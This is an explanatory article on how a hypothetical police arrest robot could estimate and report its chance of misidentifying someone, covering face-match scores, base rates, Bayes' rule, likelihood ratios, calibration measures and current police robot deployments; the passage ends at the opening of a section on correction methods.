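# Robots that report how likely they are to be wrong before they act

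## What such a robot would report, and what police robots do today

A robot can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, report that estimate before it acts, and hold back when the estimate is too high. Engineers call the estimating "uncertainty quantification" and the holding back "abstention". Both are useful wherever machines make decisions that are hard to undo, such as in driving and medicine. Policing is an especially clear case because a mistaken identification harms someone who had nothing to do with the matter, and police have already arrested innocent people after face-recognition software misidentified them.

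The example throughout is a hypothetical arrest robot that patrols a street. Its camera picks up a face, and its software compares it with a photograph of someone police want to arrest. Before acting, the robot reports a 4 percent chance that this is the wrong person. It could then detain the person, call officers, move closer for a better look, or let the person walk on.

The 4 percent is an error probability, the chance that the robot's identification is wrong given everything it has observed. Face-recognition software normally produces a similarity score instead, which measures how closely two face images match. A score of 96 out of 100 does not mean a 4 percent chance of error.

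### Four separate doubts

Even an accurate 4 percent covers only doubt about who the person is. That doubt may arise because the wanted man's photograph is ten years old, the light is poor, or he has a brother who looks much like him.

A face match provides no evidence about whether the wanted person committed the offence. Suppose the investigators' evidence makes it 70 percent likely that their suspect did it. If the robot reports a 96 percent chance that it has found the suspect, the chance that the person on the street is the offender is about 0.96 × 0.70, or 67 percent (leaving aside the remote possibility that the robot mistook the real offender for the suspect). An officer who heard only "96 percent" could easily take it as the chance that the person is the offender.

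An arrest can also be unlawful when the identification is right. A court may have withdrawn the warrant, or the law may allow only human officers to make arrests. These questions depend mostly on records and legal rules, so the probability that a face match is correct does not settle them. A person's guilt does not make an arrest lawful either, and an officer can lawfully arrest someone who later proves innocent.

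The robot may also fall, grip too hard or hit a passer-by, however certain it is about the face. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* describes an accident that did not involve identifying anyone. In 2016 a security robot made by the Californian company Knightscope rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it.

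The four doubts can change independently. A sharper camera may cut the chance of a wrong identification from 4 percent to 1 percent without changing the evidence against the suspect, the status of the warrant or the strength of the robot's grip. A robot meant to be open about all its doubts would therefore have to report on each of them, and for lawfulness it might have to refer the question to a person instead of giving a number.

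### Errors, thresholds and base rates

In an invented example, 1,000 people walk past the arrest robot at a railway station in one day. Four of them are on its watchlist, the stored faces of people the police are seeking. The software gives each passer-by a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the robot raises an alert if the score is at or above a threshold, here 80.

By evening the robot has raised 12 alerts. Three are for wanted people. The other nine are false positives, or false alerts, for people who resemble someone on the watchlist. The fourth wanted person scored 74 and walked past, which is a false negative, or miss. Wanted people make up 4 in 1,000 of those the robot looks at. This proportion is the base rate, and it takes no account of evidence from the face.

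Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the robot miss more wanted people. At 90, it might alert on two wanted people and two others, which is seven fewer false alerts and one more missed wanted person. If the scores of wanted people overlap with everyone else's, as they do here, no threshold removes both kinds of error.

The same day at the station also yields two very different error rates. With the threshold at 80, the robot wrongly flagged nine of the 996 people who were not wanted, which is under 1 percent. But nine of its 12 alerts were wrong, which is 75 percent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the smaller figure, but the larger one matters more to somebody the robot has just flagged. The arrest robot's 4 percent is the same kind of figure as the 75 percent. For it to be accurate over many cases, 24 out of every 25 people flagged at that level would have to be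 the right ones. The gap between the station's two figures comes largely from the low base rate. When nearly everyone who walks past is not wanted, even a small error rate produces many false alerts.

### Where the aim came from

Researchers wanted machines to report their uncertainty before today's police robots existed. In May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla running on Autopilot when a tractor-trailer crossed the road. Apparently neither he nor the car's sensors detected its white side against a bright sky. That October the University of Cambridge's *Enhancing the reliability of artificial intelligence* (2016) used the crash to introduce the work of Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering there. Ghahramani described the whole mathematics of machine learning as a way of handling uncertainty. A learning system starts out very unsure and becomes surer as it receives data, and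 he wanted machines that make decisions to make clear how sure they are: "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us." One method was to build in a stage at which the machine tests its own certainty and reports the result. His group had already launched the Automatic Statistician, a program that looks for patterns in a dataset and writes a report on them, including how sure it is of its predictions. His colleague Adrian Weller wanted systems to detect when their surroundings had changed too much for them to work reliably, then raise an alert and perhaps switch to a safety mode. For example, a driverless car might hand over to a human on a foggy night in heavy traffic.

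The article stated an aim and reported no test of whether any machine's uncertainty estimates were accurate. Roboticists had begun experiments on self-assessment a few years earlier. By 2024, the aim was commonly described as building systems that "know what they don't know". In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) still called this an open research problem, though they judged that methods designed for the purpose improve a system's uncertainty estimates in most settings.

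### Police robots in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no published account describes a robot arresting someone on its own. Police and security firms now use machines to watch, warn and follow people and to pass on information, while human officers make the stops and arrests. Some of these machines come much closer than others to the arrest robot.

Traffic robots are the furthest from reporting how likely they are to be wrong. Hangzhou, in eastern China, put 15 of them on duty on 1 May 2026. Each is 1.88 metres tall, moves on a four-wheel chassis and makes police hand signals in time with the traffic lights, while its cameras pick out riders without helmets and vehicles over the stop line. According to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the robot speaks to the offender, and if three reminders have no effect, the system stores a record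 and sends it to a traffic police early warning centre. Popa (2026) writes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that a human there decides what happens next, and that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment. The robot does not need to know who anyone is to do this job, and in the city's example it addresses a rider as "the gentleman in black".

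The manufacturer, SUPCON Information, told Reuters that its robots recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy, according to a report published in The Standard as *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Unlike the arrest robot's 4 percent, this figure averages over all of the robots' work and does not separate false alerts from misses. The same report notes that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the cameras and radar, so accuracy is probably below average for a rider on a wet evening, and nothing suggests that the robot reports the difference. The company also says the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings since May, which Reuters could not verify. If one warning in 20 were mistaken, about 8,500 would have been undeserved. A city can tolerate that error rate when the robots only give polite reminders, but not if they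 made arrests.

Other Chinese cities use similar machines. In Shenzhen, a robot on a platform has whistled and gestured at offenders since March 2026. The local government says pilots there may extend to alcohol checkpoints and evidence collection, according to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026). Two humanoids near an exhibition centre in Shanghai direct traffic, patrol and detect violations. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) gives their title as auxiliary police officers. The Shenzhen district of Bantian has opened a robot police station with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and patrol vehicles. Relying partly on social-media posts, NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) lists detecting suspicious behaviour among their tasks. It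 also reports the authorities' position that the robots assist officers and do not replace them.

The nearest real counterpart to the arrest robot is a humanoid patrol robot that searches for wanted faces, which Thai police stationed at the Songkran new-year festival in Nakhon Pathom province in April 2025. The Nation's *Thailand unveils “AI Police Cyborg 1.0”* (2025) describes how it combines its own cameras with CCTV and drone footage and notifies officers when it detects a wanted or "high-risk" person. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford describes the same division of labour between robot and officers. Pattaya Mail's *AI Police Cyborg 1.0 helps Thai police nab 14 fugitives* reports that the robot contributed to the arrest of 14 people with outstanding warrants, after deployments that included a cockfighting arena, a night market and a shopping mall. This evidence is thin. The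 count comes from the police, who don't give the number of faces scanned or of alerts that named the wrong person, so the 14 arrests could have come from 15 alerts or from 500.

Dubai's police have a self-driving patrol vehicle, the DPR 02, which *Self-Driving Dubai Police robot 'DPR 02' to be deployed* (Borbon, 2025) describes as a complement to human officers. An upgraded version recognises wanted people by their faces and wanted cars by their number plates. When it detects suspected criminal behaviour, it alerts the police operations room and officers take over, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026). ČT24's *V Dubaji policistům pomáhá hlídkový robot s AI* reports that it can also follow a suspect and launch a drone where the ground is impassable. No account describes it seizing anyone. Much of this information comes from an exhibition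 stand and describes the vehicle's features, without results from use on the street.

American patrol robots are older and have a worse record. Knightscope's machines could compare camera images with police databases of persons of interest, flag matches and alert officers, according to *What the Watchbot Sees*. 404 Media and the non-profit outlet Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015 and found that at least 13 had ended. Dublin, Ohio, dropped its Knightscope robot after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no arrests.

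An alert can put someone at risk even when officers make the final decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in 2021 that a robot endangers a person as soon as it flags them as suspicious and calls the police, because encounters with police can be deadly. On this view, the arrest robot needs a reliable error probability even if it never touches anyone. The argument seems right, though the amount of danger also depends on what the officers do with the alert before they approach.

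Robot dogs in Atlanta have been physically closest to an arrest, and they depend most on people. The security firm Undaunted keeps 134 units in apartment complexes across the metropolitan area, and one of its robot dogs helped lead police to a murder suspect, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor* describes how the firm's robots responded to car break-ins in May 2026. One robot tracked the suspects while another relayed descriptions to police, and a robot kept one suspect at bay near a trash compactor until officers took him into custody. The robots are unarmed and have human pilots. In WSB-TV's *Robot security helps catch break-in suspect at Atlanta apartments*, police say they confirmed a suspect's identity by speaking with a robot's operator. The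 operator was a human witness looking through a camera, and face recognition played no part in either account.

Police drones mostly get a camera to a place quickly. Dubai has drone stations that respond to emergency calls and cover half of the emirate's urban areas, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveils smart traffic systems, AI and robotic patrols* (2026), which does not describe the drones stopping people. In the Thai system, drone footage goes into the face-search software, so a drone can supply the image that leads to an alert without doing any matching itself.

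The RT-G, a Chinese spherical robot from Logon Technology, recognises faces, pursues suspects on land and water, and catches them with nets while alerting the authorities, according to the OECD's *China Deploys AI-Powered Spherical Crime-Fighting Robot* (2024). The entry is an AI-generated summary of what the machine can do, and it documents no arrest. Still, it suggests that the hardware needed to net a person after a face match already exists.

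None of these accounts mentions a confidence figure for an individual alert, though the software may still produce one. Face-recognition programs generally compute a similarity score and compare it with a threshold, so the Thai and Dubai systems very probably have a score for every face they flag. There is no record of whether officers see these scores, and a similarity score is not a probability of error.

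## From a face-match score to the probability of a wrong identification

Turning a similarity score into an error probability requires two pieces of information that the score doesn't contain. The first is how much more often the software gives such a score to two photographs of the same person than to photographs of two different people. The second is the base rate of true matches in the place where the robot is working.

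### How a face matcher produces a score

The arrest robot's software first finds the face in the camera picture, then turns and crops the picture so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. If it finds no face, it produces no score, and the robot won't identify the person even if they are wanted.

A neural network converts the cropped picture into a vector, a long list of numbers also called an embedding or a template. Developers train the network on many photographs until it tends to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people. The individual numbers usually don't correspond to a recognizable feature, such as the width of the nose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software from many countries and publishes a report card for each algorithm. Its card for an algorithm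 by the developer Recognito lists a template size of 2,564 bytes, enough for about 640 numbers at four bytes each. The algorithm takes just over a second to produce a template.

The software also makes a vector from the wanted person's photograph and compares the two. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) for the passer-by and (0.8, 0.6) for the wanted man. Both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. This score is not a probability, because it depends only on the two photographs and would be the same whether one other person in the city or ten thousand others scored as high.

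Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from inside NIST's testing programme. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, by two University of Virginia researchers, compares the threshold to a control knob that vendors or agencies set quietly, although it affects when police action begins.

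### Checking one identity and searching for many

A passport gate performs one-to-one verification. The traveller claims an identity, and the software checks it by comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. The arrest robot could do the same if it asked people for identity cards, though a match would only confirm that the card belongs to the person holding it.

To find wanted people who don't identify themselves, the robot has to compare every face it sees with everyone on its watchlist. This is called a one-to-many search. With 500 people on the list, the software makes 500 comparisons for each passer-by, and each comparison could match the passer-by to the wrong person.

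Searches also differ in whether the person is expected to be in the database. NIST contrasts access control at an office, where staff should be in the database, with a casino that looks for compulsive gamblers and presumes that a given visitor is not one. The arrest robot's searches are like the casino's, because nearly everyone it sees is absent from its watchlist.

Police investigators also often use the software to get a fixed number of candidates to review for a picture of an unknown suspect. In Grother's illustration, it returns eight faces with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, and would return eight even if the suspect were not in the gallery. He therefore puts the false alarm rate at 100 percent whenever the suspect is absent, and relies on human reviewers to reject the candidates. A robot acting without a reviewer would need a threshold. At 3.0, the software would return only the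 top candidate, without showing that the runner-up had scored 2.998.

The user may also be able to change the threshold after seeing the result. Grother gives an example modelled on the software of Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police. A search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing. The investigator can then lower the threshold to 42 and receive two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. An officer who hears only that "the software found a match" can't tell which threshold was used.

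### What an "85 percent match" means

Florida investigators' software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the charges only after he had spent nearly three months in jail. A face matcher's percentage is normally a similarity score on a scale the developer chose, not the probability that the match is correct.

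Those scales have little in common. Grother ran four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An IDEMIA algorithm from 2024 gave a score of 6,803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than five in ten million comparisons between different people would produce scores that high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but counted as a failed match, because about two in 1,000 comparisons between different people would reach it. A Cogent algorithm from 2014 gave 2,521, a score that nearly half of all comparisons between different people would reach.

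A developer could make the scores easier to interpret by publishing the false-match rate at each one. Suppose that only one in 100,000 comparisons between different people scores 85 or higher. That rate is the chance of such a score if the two people are different, whereas the officer wants the chance that they are different given such a score. These chances can differ greatly, as they did at the railway station in the earlier example, so the published rate should not be read as the chance that a match is wrong.

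### Error rates in NIST's tests

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) defines two error rates for gallery searches. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return someone. Each search counts once in these rates, however many comparisons it involves.

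Miss rates depend heavily on the photograph. The table gives NIST's figures for the Recognito algorithm and for the best algorithm in each category, all with a gallery of 1.6 million people. A miss here means the right person was not first on the list.

| Photograph used for the search | Recognito | Lowest rate of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Webcam picture | 0.61% | 0.54% |
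| Profile mugshot | 6.01% | 5.17% |
| Border photograph, searched against visa photographs | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| Kiosk photograph, searched against visa photographs | 4.05% | 3.87% |

The same algorithm missed about 67 times as many people in profile as from the front. These tests used no threshold, so a correct match counted even when its score was low. A robot that alerts only above a threshold would miss more people.

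Recognito submitted this algorithm in November 2023, and the best software has since improved. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, but it gave no absolute rates. NIST suspended its face tests in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Figures from before and after the break may therefore come from different photographs.

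A miss rate is more informative alongside the false positive rate. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15 percent of people in the gallery and falsely flagged one in 1,000 of those who were not, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). That false positive rate would be poor for a patrol robot, which would stop 50 innocent people for every 50,000 it saw at a busy station. But the robot's watchlist would be much shorter than NIST's galleries, and a shorter list produces fewer false alerts.

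NIST noted in 2020 that its low error rates come mostly from photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 percent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. The software has since improved. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from pictures taken between 2003 and 2021, including one in shadow and one with his head turned 90 degrees. This demonstration used only one man's photographs, and a few of his other pictures still produced weak matches or none. He lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury as the remaining causes of error. Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm missed 15.5 percent of females and 22.3 percent of males when the search came ten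 years after a gallery photograph taken in their early teens.

The arrest robot would photograph people who are walking, looking elsewhere and possibly wearing hats, so NIST's mugshot figures are only a lower limit on the errors to expect in the street. NIST has a separate evaluation for faces in video of people who are not cooperating.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the evidence from a face with the base rate. Let W mean that the passer-by is a wanted person and E mean the evidence, such as an alert. For any W and E,

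P(W given E) = P(E given W) × P(W) ÷ P(E)

P(not W given E) = P(E given not W) × P(not W) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(E), which is awkward to estimate. What remains is the rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75 percent. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio, P(E given W) ÷ P(E given not W), is how many times more probable the evidence is if this is a wanted person than if it is someone else. The error probability is 1 ÷ (1 + posterior odds).

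Suppose 50,000 people who are not on the watchlist and ten who are walk through a station in a day. The robot wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the people who are not on the list and detects 90 percent of those who are. The prior odds that a person is on the list are 10 to 50,000, or 1 to 5,000. The likelihood ratio of an alert is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1.8 to 1 that a flagged person is on the list, so the probability that an alert is wrong is 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 36 percent.

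Counting people gives the same answer. The robot should raise about nine true alerts and five false ones, so 5 of 14 alerts, or 36 percent, would be false. If only one wanted person passes, the expected number of true alerts falls to 0.9, while the number of false alerts stays at about five.

| Wanted people among the passers-by | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
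|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 85% |

The software, camera and threshold are the same in every row, and only the crowd changes. A manufacturer therefore can't give a single error probability for the robot. If the robot correctly reports a 5 percent chance of error during a festival that attracts many wanted people, the same figure would be much too low on an ordinary Tuesday.

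The rule also gives the likelihood ratio the robot would need before it could report a 4 percent chance of error, which corresponds to posterior odds of 24 to 1. With ten wanted people in the crowd, the ratio would have to be 24 × 5,000 = 120,000. At 90 percent detection, the robot could then flag only about one innocent person in 133,000. With one wanted person, it could flag only one in 1.3 million.

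The 36 percent is an average over all alerts, and a robot that has the actual score can give a better estimate. Suppose seven of the 14 alerts have scores above 95 and one of them is false, while four of the seven lower-scoring alerts are false. The robot should then report about a 14 percent chance of error for an alert above 95 and 57 percent for one below. To do this, it needs a separate likelihood ratio for each range of scores.

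### The size of the gallery

Searching a larger gallery produces more false matches even if the software is no worse at comparing two faces. For unrelated people,

expected false candidates = false-match rate per comparison × number of faces searched

With a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of a gallery of 40 million faces produces about 40 false candidates. If the right person is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about 41 people above the threshold. If he isn't in the gallery, all 40 are wrong. With a gallery of 1,000 faces and the same threshold, only about one search in 1,000 would produce a false candidate.

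Grother notes that Apple claims a false-match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the face lock on its phones. That rate suits a phone, where the lock makes a one-to-one comparison, but it would be of little use for identifying a stranger from a national database. Even a false-match rate below five in ten million, as in the strongest results of his Lennon test, could produce up to 20 false candidates among 40 million people.

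The station example used a false-alert rate for each passer-by, which already accounts for the size of the watchlist. With 500 people on the list, one false alert per 10,000 passers-by means about one false match per five million comparisons. If police extended the list to 5,000 people and kept the same threshold, the robot would falsely flag about 50 people a day instead of five. The share of alerts that are wrong would not necessarily rise tenfold, because the longer list might include more people who pass through the station. But the share would rise if most of the added people lived elsewhere.

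Some pairs of people are more likely to be falsely matched than others, which this arithmetic ignores. Grother attributes some of the high false scores in a gallery of 12 million mugshots to twins and siblings, and about 0.7 percent of people in the United States are identical twins. False-match rates also differ by age and ethnic group. With an average of five false alerts a day, a commuter who resembles a wanted man may therefore be flagged repeatedly.

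### From scores to likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists already convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios for use in court. They run the software on many pairs of images of the same person and many pairs of images of different people. The likelihood ratio for a score is its frequency among the same-person pairs divided by its frequency among the different-person pairs.

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) demonstrated the method with simulated fingerprints. The researchers blurred, distorted and partly covered one impression in each pair to resemble a crime-scene mark, and a program scored the pair's similarity. A score of 6 had a likelihood ratio near 0.1, which made it less likely that the two impressions came from the same source. At 13 the ratio was near 1, so the comparison was uninformative, and at 20 it was near 10. But the ratio for a given score changed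 when the researchers used different plausible assumptions about how the scores were distributed.

Such assumptions matter most at very high scores, which an arrest robot would rely on. Suppose a laboratory compares a million pairs of different people and none reaches a given score. The true rate might be one in two million or one in two billion, and the likelihood ratio would be a thousand times larger in the second case. Researchers can check a conversion method by simulating a population whose true likelihood ratios are known, as *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) did. A score that measures only resemblance can also mislead, because a close resemblance to a man with common features is weaker evidence than an equally close resemblance to a man with unusual ones.

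Converting a face score to a likelihood ratio takes a large set of reference photographs that match the case in image quality and demographic group, according to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a survey of forensic methods. The arrest robot would need pictures from its own camera, at street distances and in street lighting, of people like those who walk past it. A likelihood ratio based on passport photographs would probably be far too high.

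Poor pictures usually lower the scores of true matches. The worse of the two photographs typically determines the score, as *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017) notes, so a perfect police photograph can't make up for a blurred view of the passer-by. Poor pictures can also create false matches. Grother shows a picture of 32 by 24 pixels producing a high score against a photograph of a different person.

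The robot should therefore use score frequencies measured on pictures of about the same quality. In an invented example, a score between 80 and 85 occurs in 10 percent of same-person comparisons and one in 100,000 different-person comparisons when the pictures are sharp, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000. In blurred pictures taken at night, the same scores occur in 5 percent of same-person comparisons and one in 1,000 different-person comparisons, which gives a ratio of 50. With prior odds of 1 to 5,000, the error probability is 33 percent for the sharp picture and 99 percent for the blurred one. The 2017 work describes software trained to predict a face picture's quality, and a robot could use such a prediction to choose which frequencies to apply.

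### When evidence can be multiplied

The robot may have evidence besides the face match. It can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether this is the wanted person, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other.

Suppose police records show that the wanted man has an anchor tattoo on his left forearm, and the robot sees such a tattoo on the person it is checking. The robot would notice the tattoo on the wanted man 90 percent of the time, and one in 500 other people have one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.002, or 450. Looking like the wanted man has little to do with having the tattoo, so the robot can multiply the 1.8 to 1 odds after the face alert by 450. This raises the odds to 810 to 1 and lowers the error probability from 36 percent to about 0.1 percent.

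A second photograph of the same face may add little evidence. If a passer-by triggered an alert because he looks like the wanted man, he will still look like him half a second later, so multiplying by 9,000 for every frame would soon produce an error probability that is far too small. A second frame helps if the first match came from a passing shadow, but the robot has to estimate how much the frame adds given the one before. The same applies to a second face-recognition program, since both programs may mistake an identical twin for the wanted man.

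Witnesses can make the same mistake as the software. In an ordinary photo line-up, police place a suspect among "fillers", people known to be innocent. An innocent suspect found through a fingerprint or a bank record has no particular reason to resemble the offender, so when a witness picks out a suspect found that way, the choice is evidence that he is the offender. But a face search selects candidates because they look like the offender. According to Reason, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Dillon, another man whom face-recognition software misidentified. The ACLU adds that police choose fillers who resemble the candidate rather than the offender. An innocent candidate may therefore be the person in the line-up who looks most like the offender.

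In an invented example, a witness picks the real offender 60 percent of the time and an innocent suspect from an ordinary investigation 10 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pick is 6. If the innocent suspect came from a face search and looks very like the offender, the witness might pick him 50 percent of the time, which would lower the ratio to 1.2. Starting from even odds, an investigator who used the ordinary ratio would calculate a 14 percent chance of error, when the correct figure is 45 percent.

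The ACLU is a party to the case, and the report of its argument gives no measured rates, but the reasoning follows from how face search works. Witnesses can still help if they remember something that was not in the picture, such as the offender's voice, height or limp. Records are better still, because they don't depend on anyone's appearance. In Richardson's case, time cards showed that he was at work when the suspect was selling the car.

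The arrest robot can act on an error of this kind. If a face search leads detectives to put the wrong man's photograph on the watchlist, the robot may later correctly identify him as the man in the photograph, even though he was not the offender.

### Who supplies the prior

A laboratory can measure the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds depend on where the robot is and whom it is looking for. Police could estimate the prior odds at a station by checking every alert for several months and following up some of the people who passed without one, which would show roughly how many wanted people go through it. A robot outside the home of a wanted man's mother could start from much higher odds than one at the station. At prior odds of 1 to 20, the same alert would have an error probability of about 0.2 percent instead of 36 percent.

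Because the result is so sensitive to the prior, a mistake hidden in the prior can distort it. If a force overestimated how many wanted people were in a poor neighbourhood, the robot would report less doubt about every match there, even though the face evidence was no better. Police might also count the same evidence twice. If a tip that the wanted man uses this station came from an earlier face alert, it shouldn't raise the prior as though it were independent information.

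One reply is that the robot doesn't need a prior. It could report that an alert is 9,000 times more probable if this is the wanted person than if it is someone else, and leave the rest to the police or a court. This would separate what the software's tests can establish from local judgements about crime and crowds. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) reports that NIST required participants in its 2012 speaker-recognition evaluation to submit their scores in this form, known as likelihood ratios.

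The reply works well for an expert who has time to explain the evidence, but less well on a street. An officer who hears "9,000 times more probable" may well take it for near certainty, when in the station example the chance of error is still 36 percent with ten wanted people in the crowd and 85 percent with one. The likelihood ratio also depends on judgement about which reference photographs and score distributions to use. A robot that acts without asking anyone can't leave the prior to others, so whoever sets its threshold in effect assumes a base rate.

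It would be better for the robot to report the likelihood ratio together with the error probability and the base rate used to calculate it, for example "36 percent chance of error, assuming ten wanted people among 50,000." A named person in the police force could set the base rate and revise it when alerts were wrong more often than the robot had reported.

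## When a stated probability can be believed

An officer can rely on the arrest robot's error probability only if it roughly matches how often the robot is wrong. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 identifications and reported a 3 percent chance of error each time. About 30 should be wrong. If investigators later find that 90 were wrong, officers who relied on the figure took three times the risk they thought they were taking.

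A robot is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Formally,

P(correct given stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and note that no practical system meets it perfectly. Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated robot would usually make between about 20 and 40 errors in those 1,000 identifications, so 36 errors would not show that it was miscalibrated.

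### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the share of identifications that are right. Ranking is the ability to give correct identifications higher confidence than mistaken ones. A robot can be good at one and poor at the other, and neither guarantees calibration.

At the station in the previous section, 64 percent of alerts were right. A robot that reports 64 percent for every alert there is calibrated, but its reports don't help officers tell correct alerts from false ones. Another robot with the same accuracy reports 99 percent for each correct alert and 98 percent for each false one. It ranks the alerts perfectly, but its figures are badly wrong, because an alert at 98 percent is never correct.

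Once officers learned what 98 percent meant, the badly calibrated robot would be far more useful to them. Engineers can often repair poor calibration in the same way, by converting each reported figure into a more accurate one, but this doesn't work for poor ranking because the reported figure lacks the information needed to correct it.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts identifications into bins by stated confidence and calculates the share that were right in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against stated confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent five cases or 500.

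The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented test of 1,000 identifications.

| Average stated confidence | Identifications | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 93% | 4 points |
| 85% | 300 | 80% | 5 points |
| 65% | 100 | 65% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.039. Even with an ECE this small, a robot that acts only on its most confident identifications would be wrong more than twice as often as it reported, because in the top bin it reported a 3 percent chance of error when the true figure was 7 percent. For such a robot, the gap in the top bin matters more than the average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

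Averaging within bins can also hide errors. Suppose half the alerts in a bin were reported at 92 percent confidence and 98 percent of them were right, while the other half were reported at 98 percent and 92 percent of them were right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95 percent, so the gap is zero even though each reported figure was off by six points. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for this reason, and adds the Brier score as a second measure.

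The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct identification and 0 for a mistaken one. Lower scores are better. The robot that reported 64 percent for every alert scores 0.23. The one that reported 99 and 98 percent scores 0.35, because each false alert at 98 percent has a squared error of 0.96. A calibrated robot that could split the same alerts into two halves, one with a 95 percent chance of being right and the other with a 33 percent chance, would score 0.13. Better calibration and better ranking both improve the score, and a developer gets the best expected score by having the robot report the true probability. But a poor score alone doesn't show whether the calibration or the ranking is at fault.

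### Why neural networks became overconfident

A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated when choosing between two answers. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network design from 1998 with a 110-layer design from 2016 on small pictures in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy.

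The training method helps explain why networks are overconfident. For each training picture, the network's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. At 90 percent the penalty is 0.105, and at 99.9 percent it is 0.001. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident about them. It then becomes too confident about pictures it hasn't seen. In one training run, the network's error rate on new pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent even though its probabilities for those pictures got worse, which raised its penalty.

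Guo and colleagues found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, but they did not claim to have proved the cause. Rudner and Toner conclude that a raw score of 99.9 percent need not indicate a better chance of being right than a score of 95 percent.

### Three ways to correct it

The usual corrections convert the network's outputs without changing the network itself. A developer fits the conversion to cases with known answers that the network did not train on.

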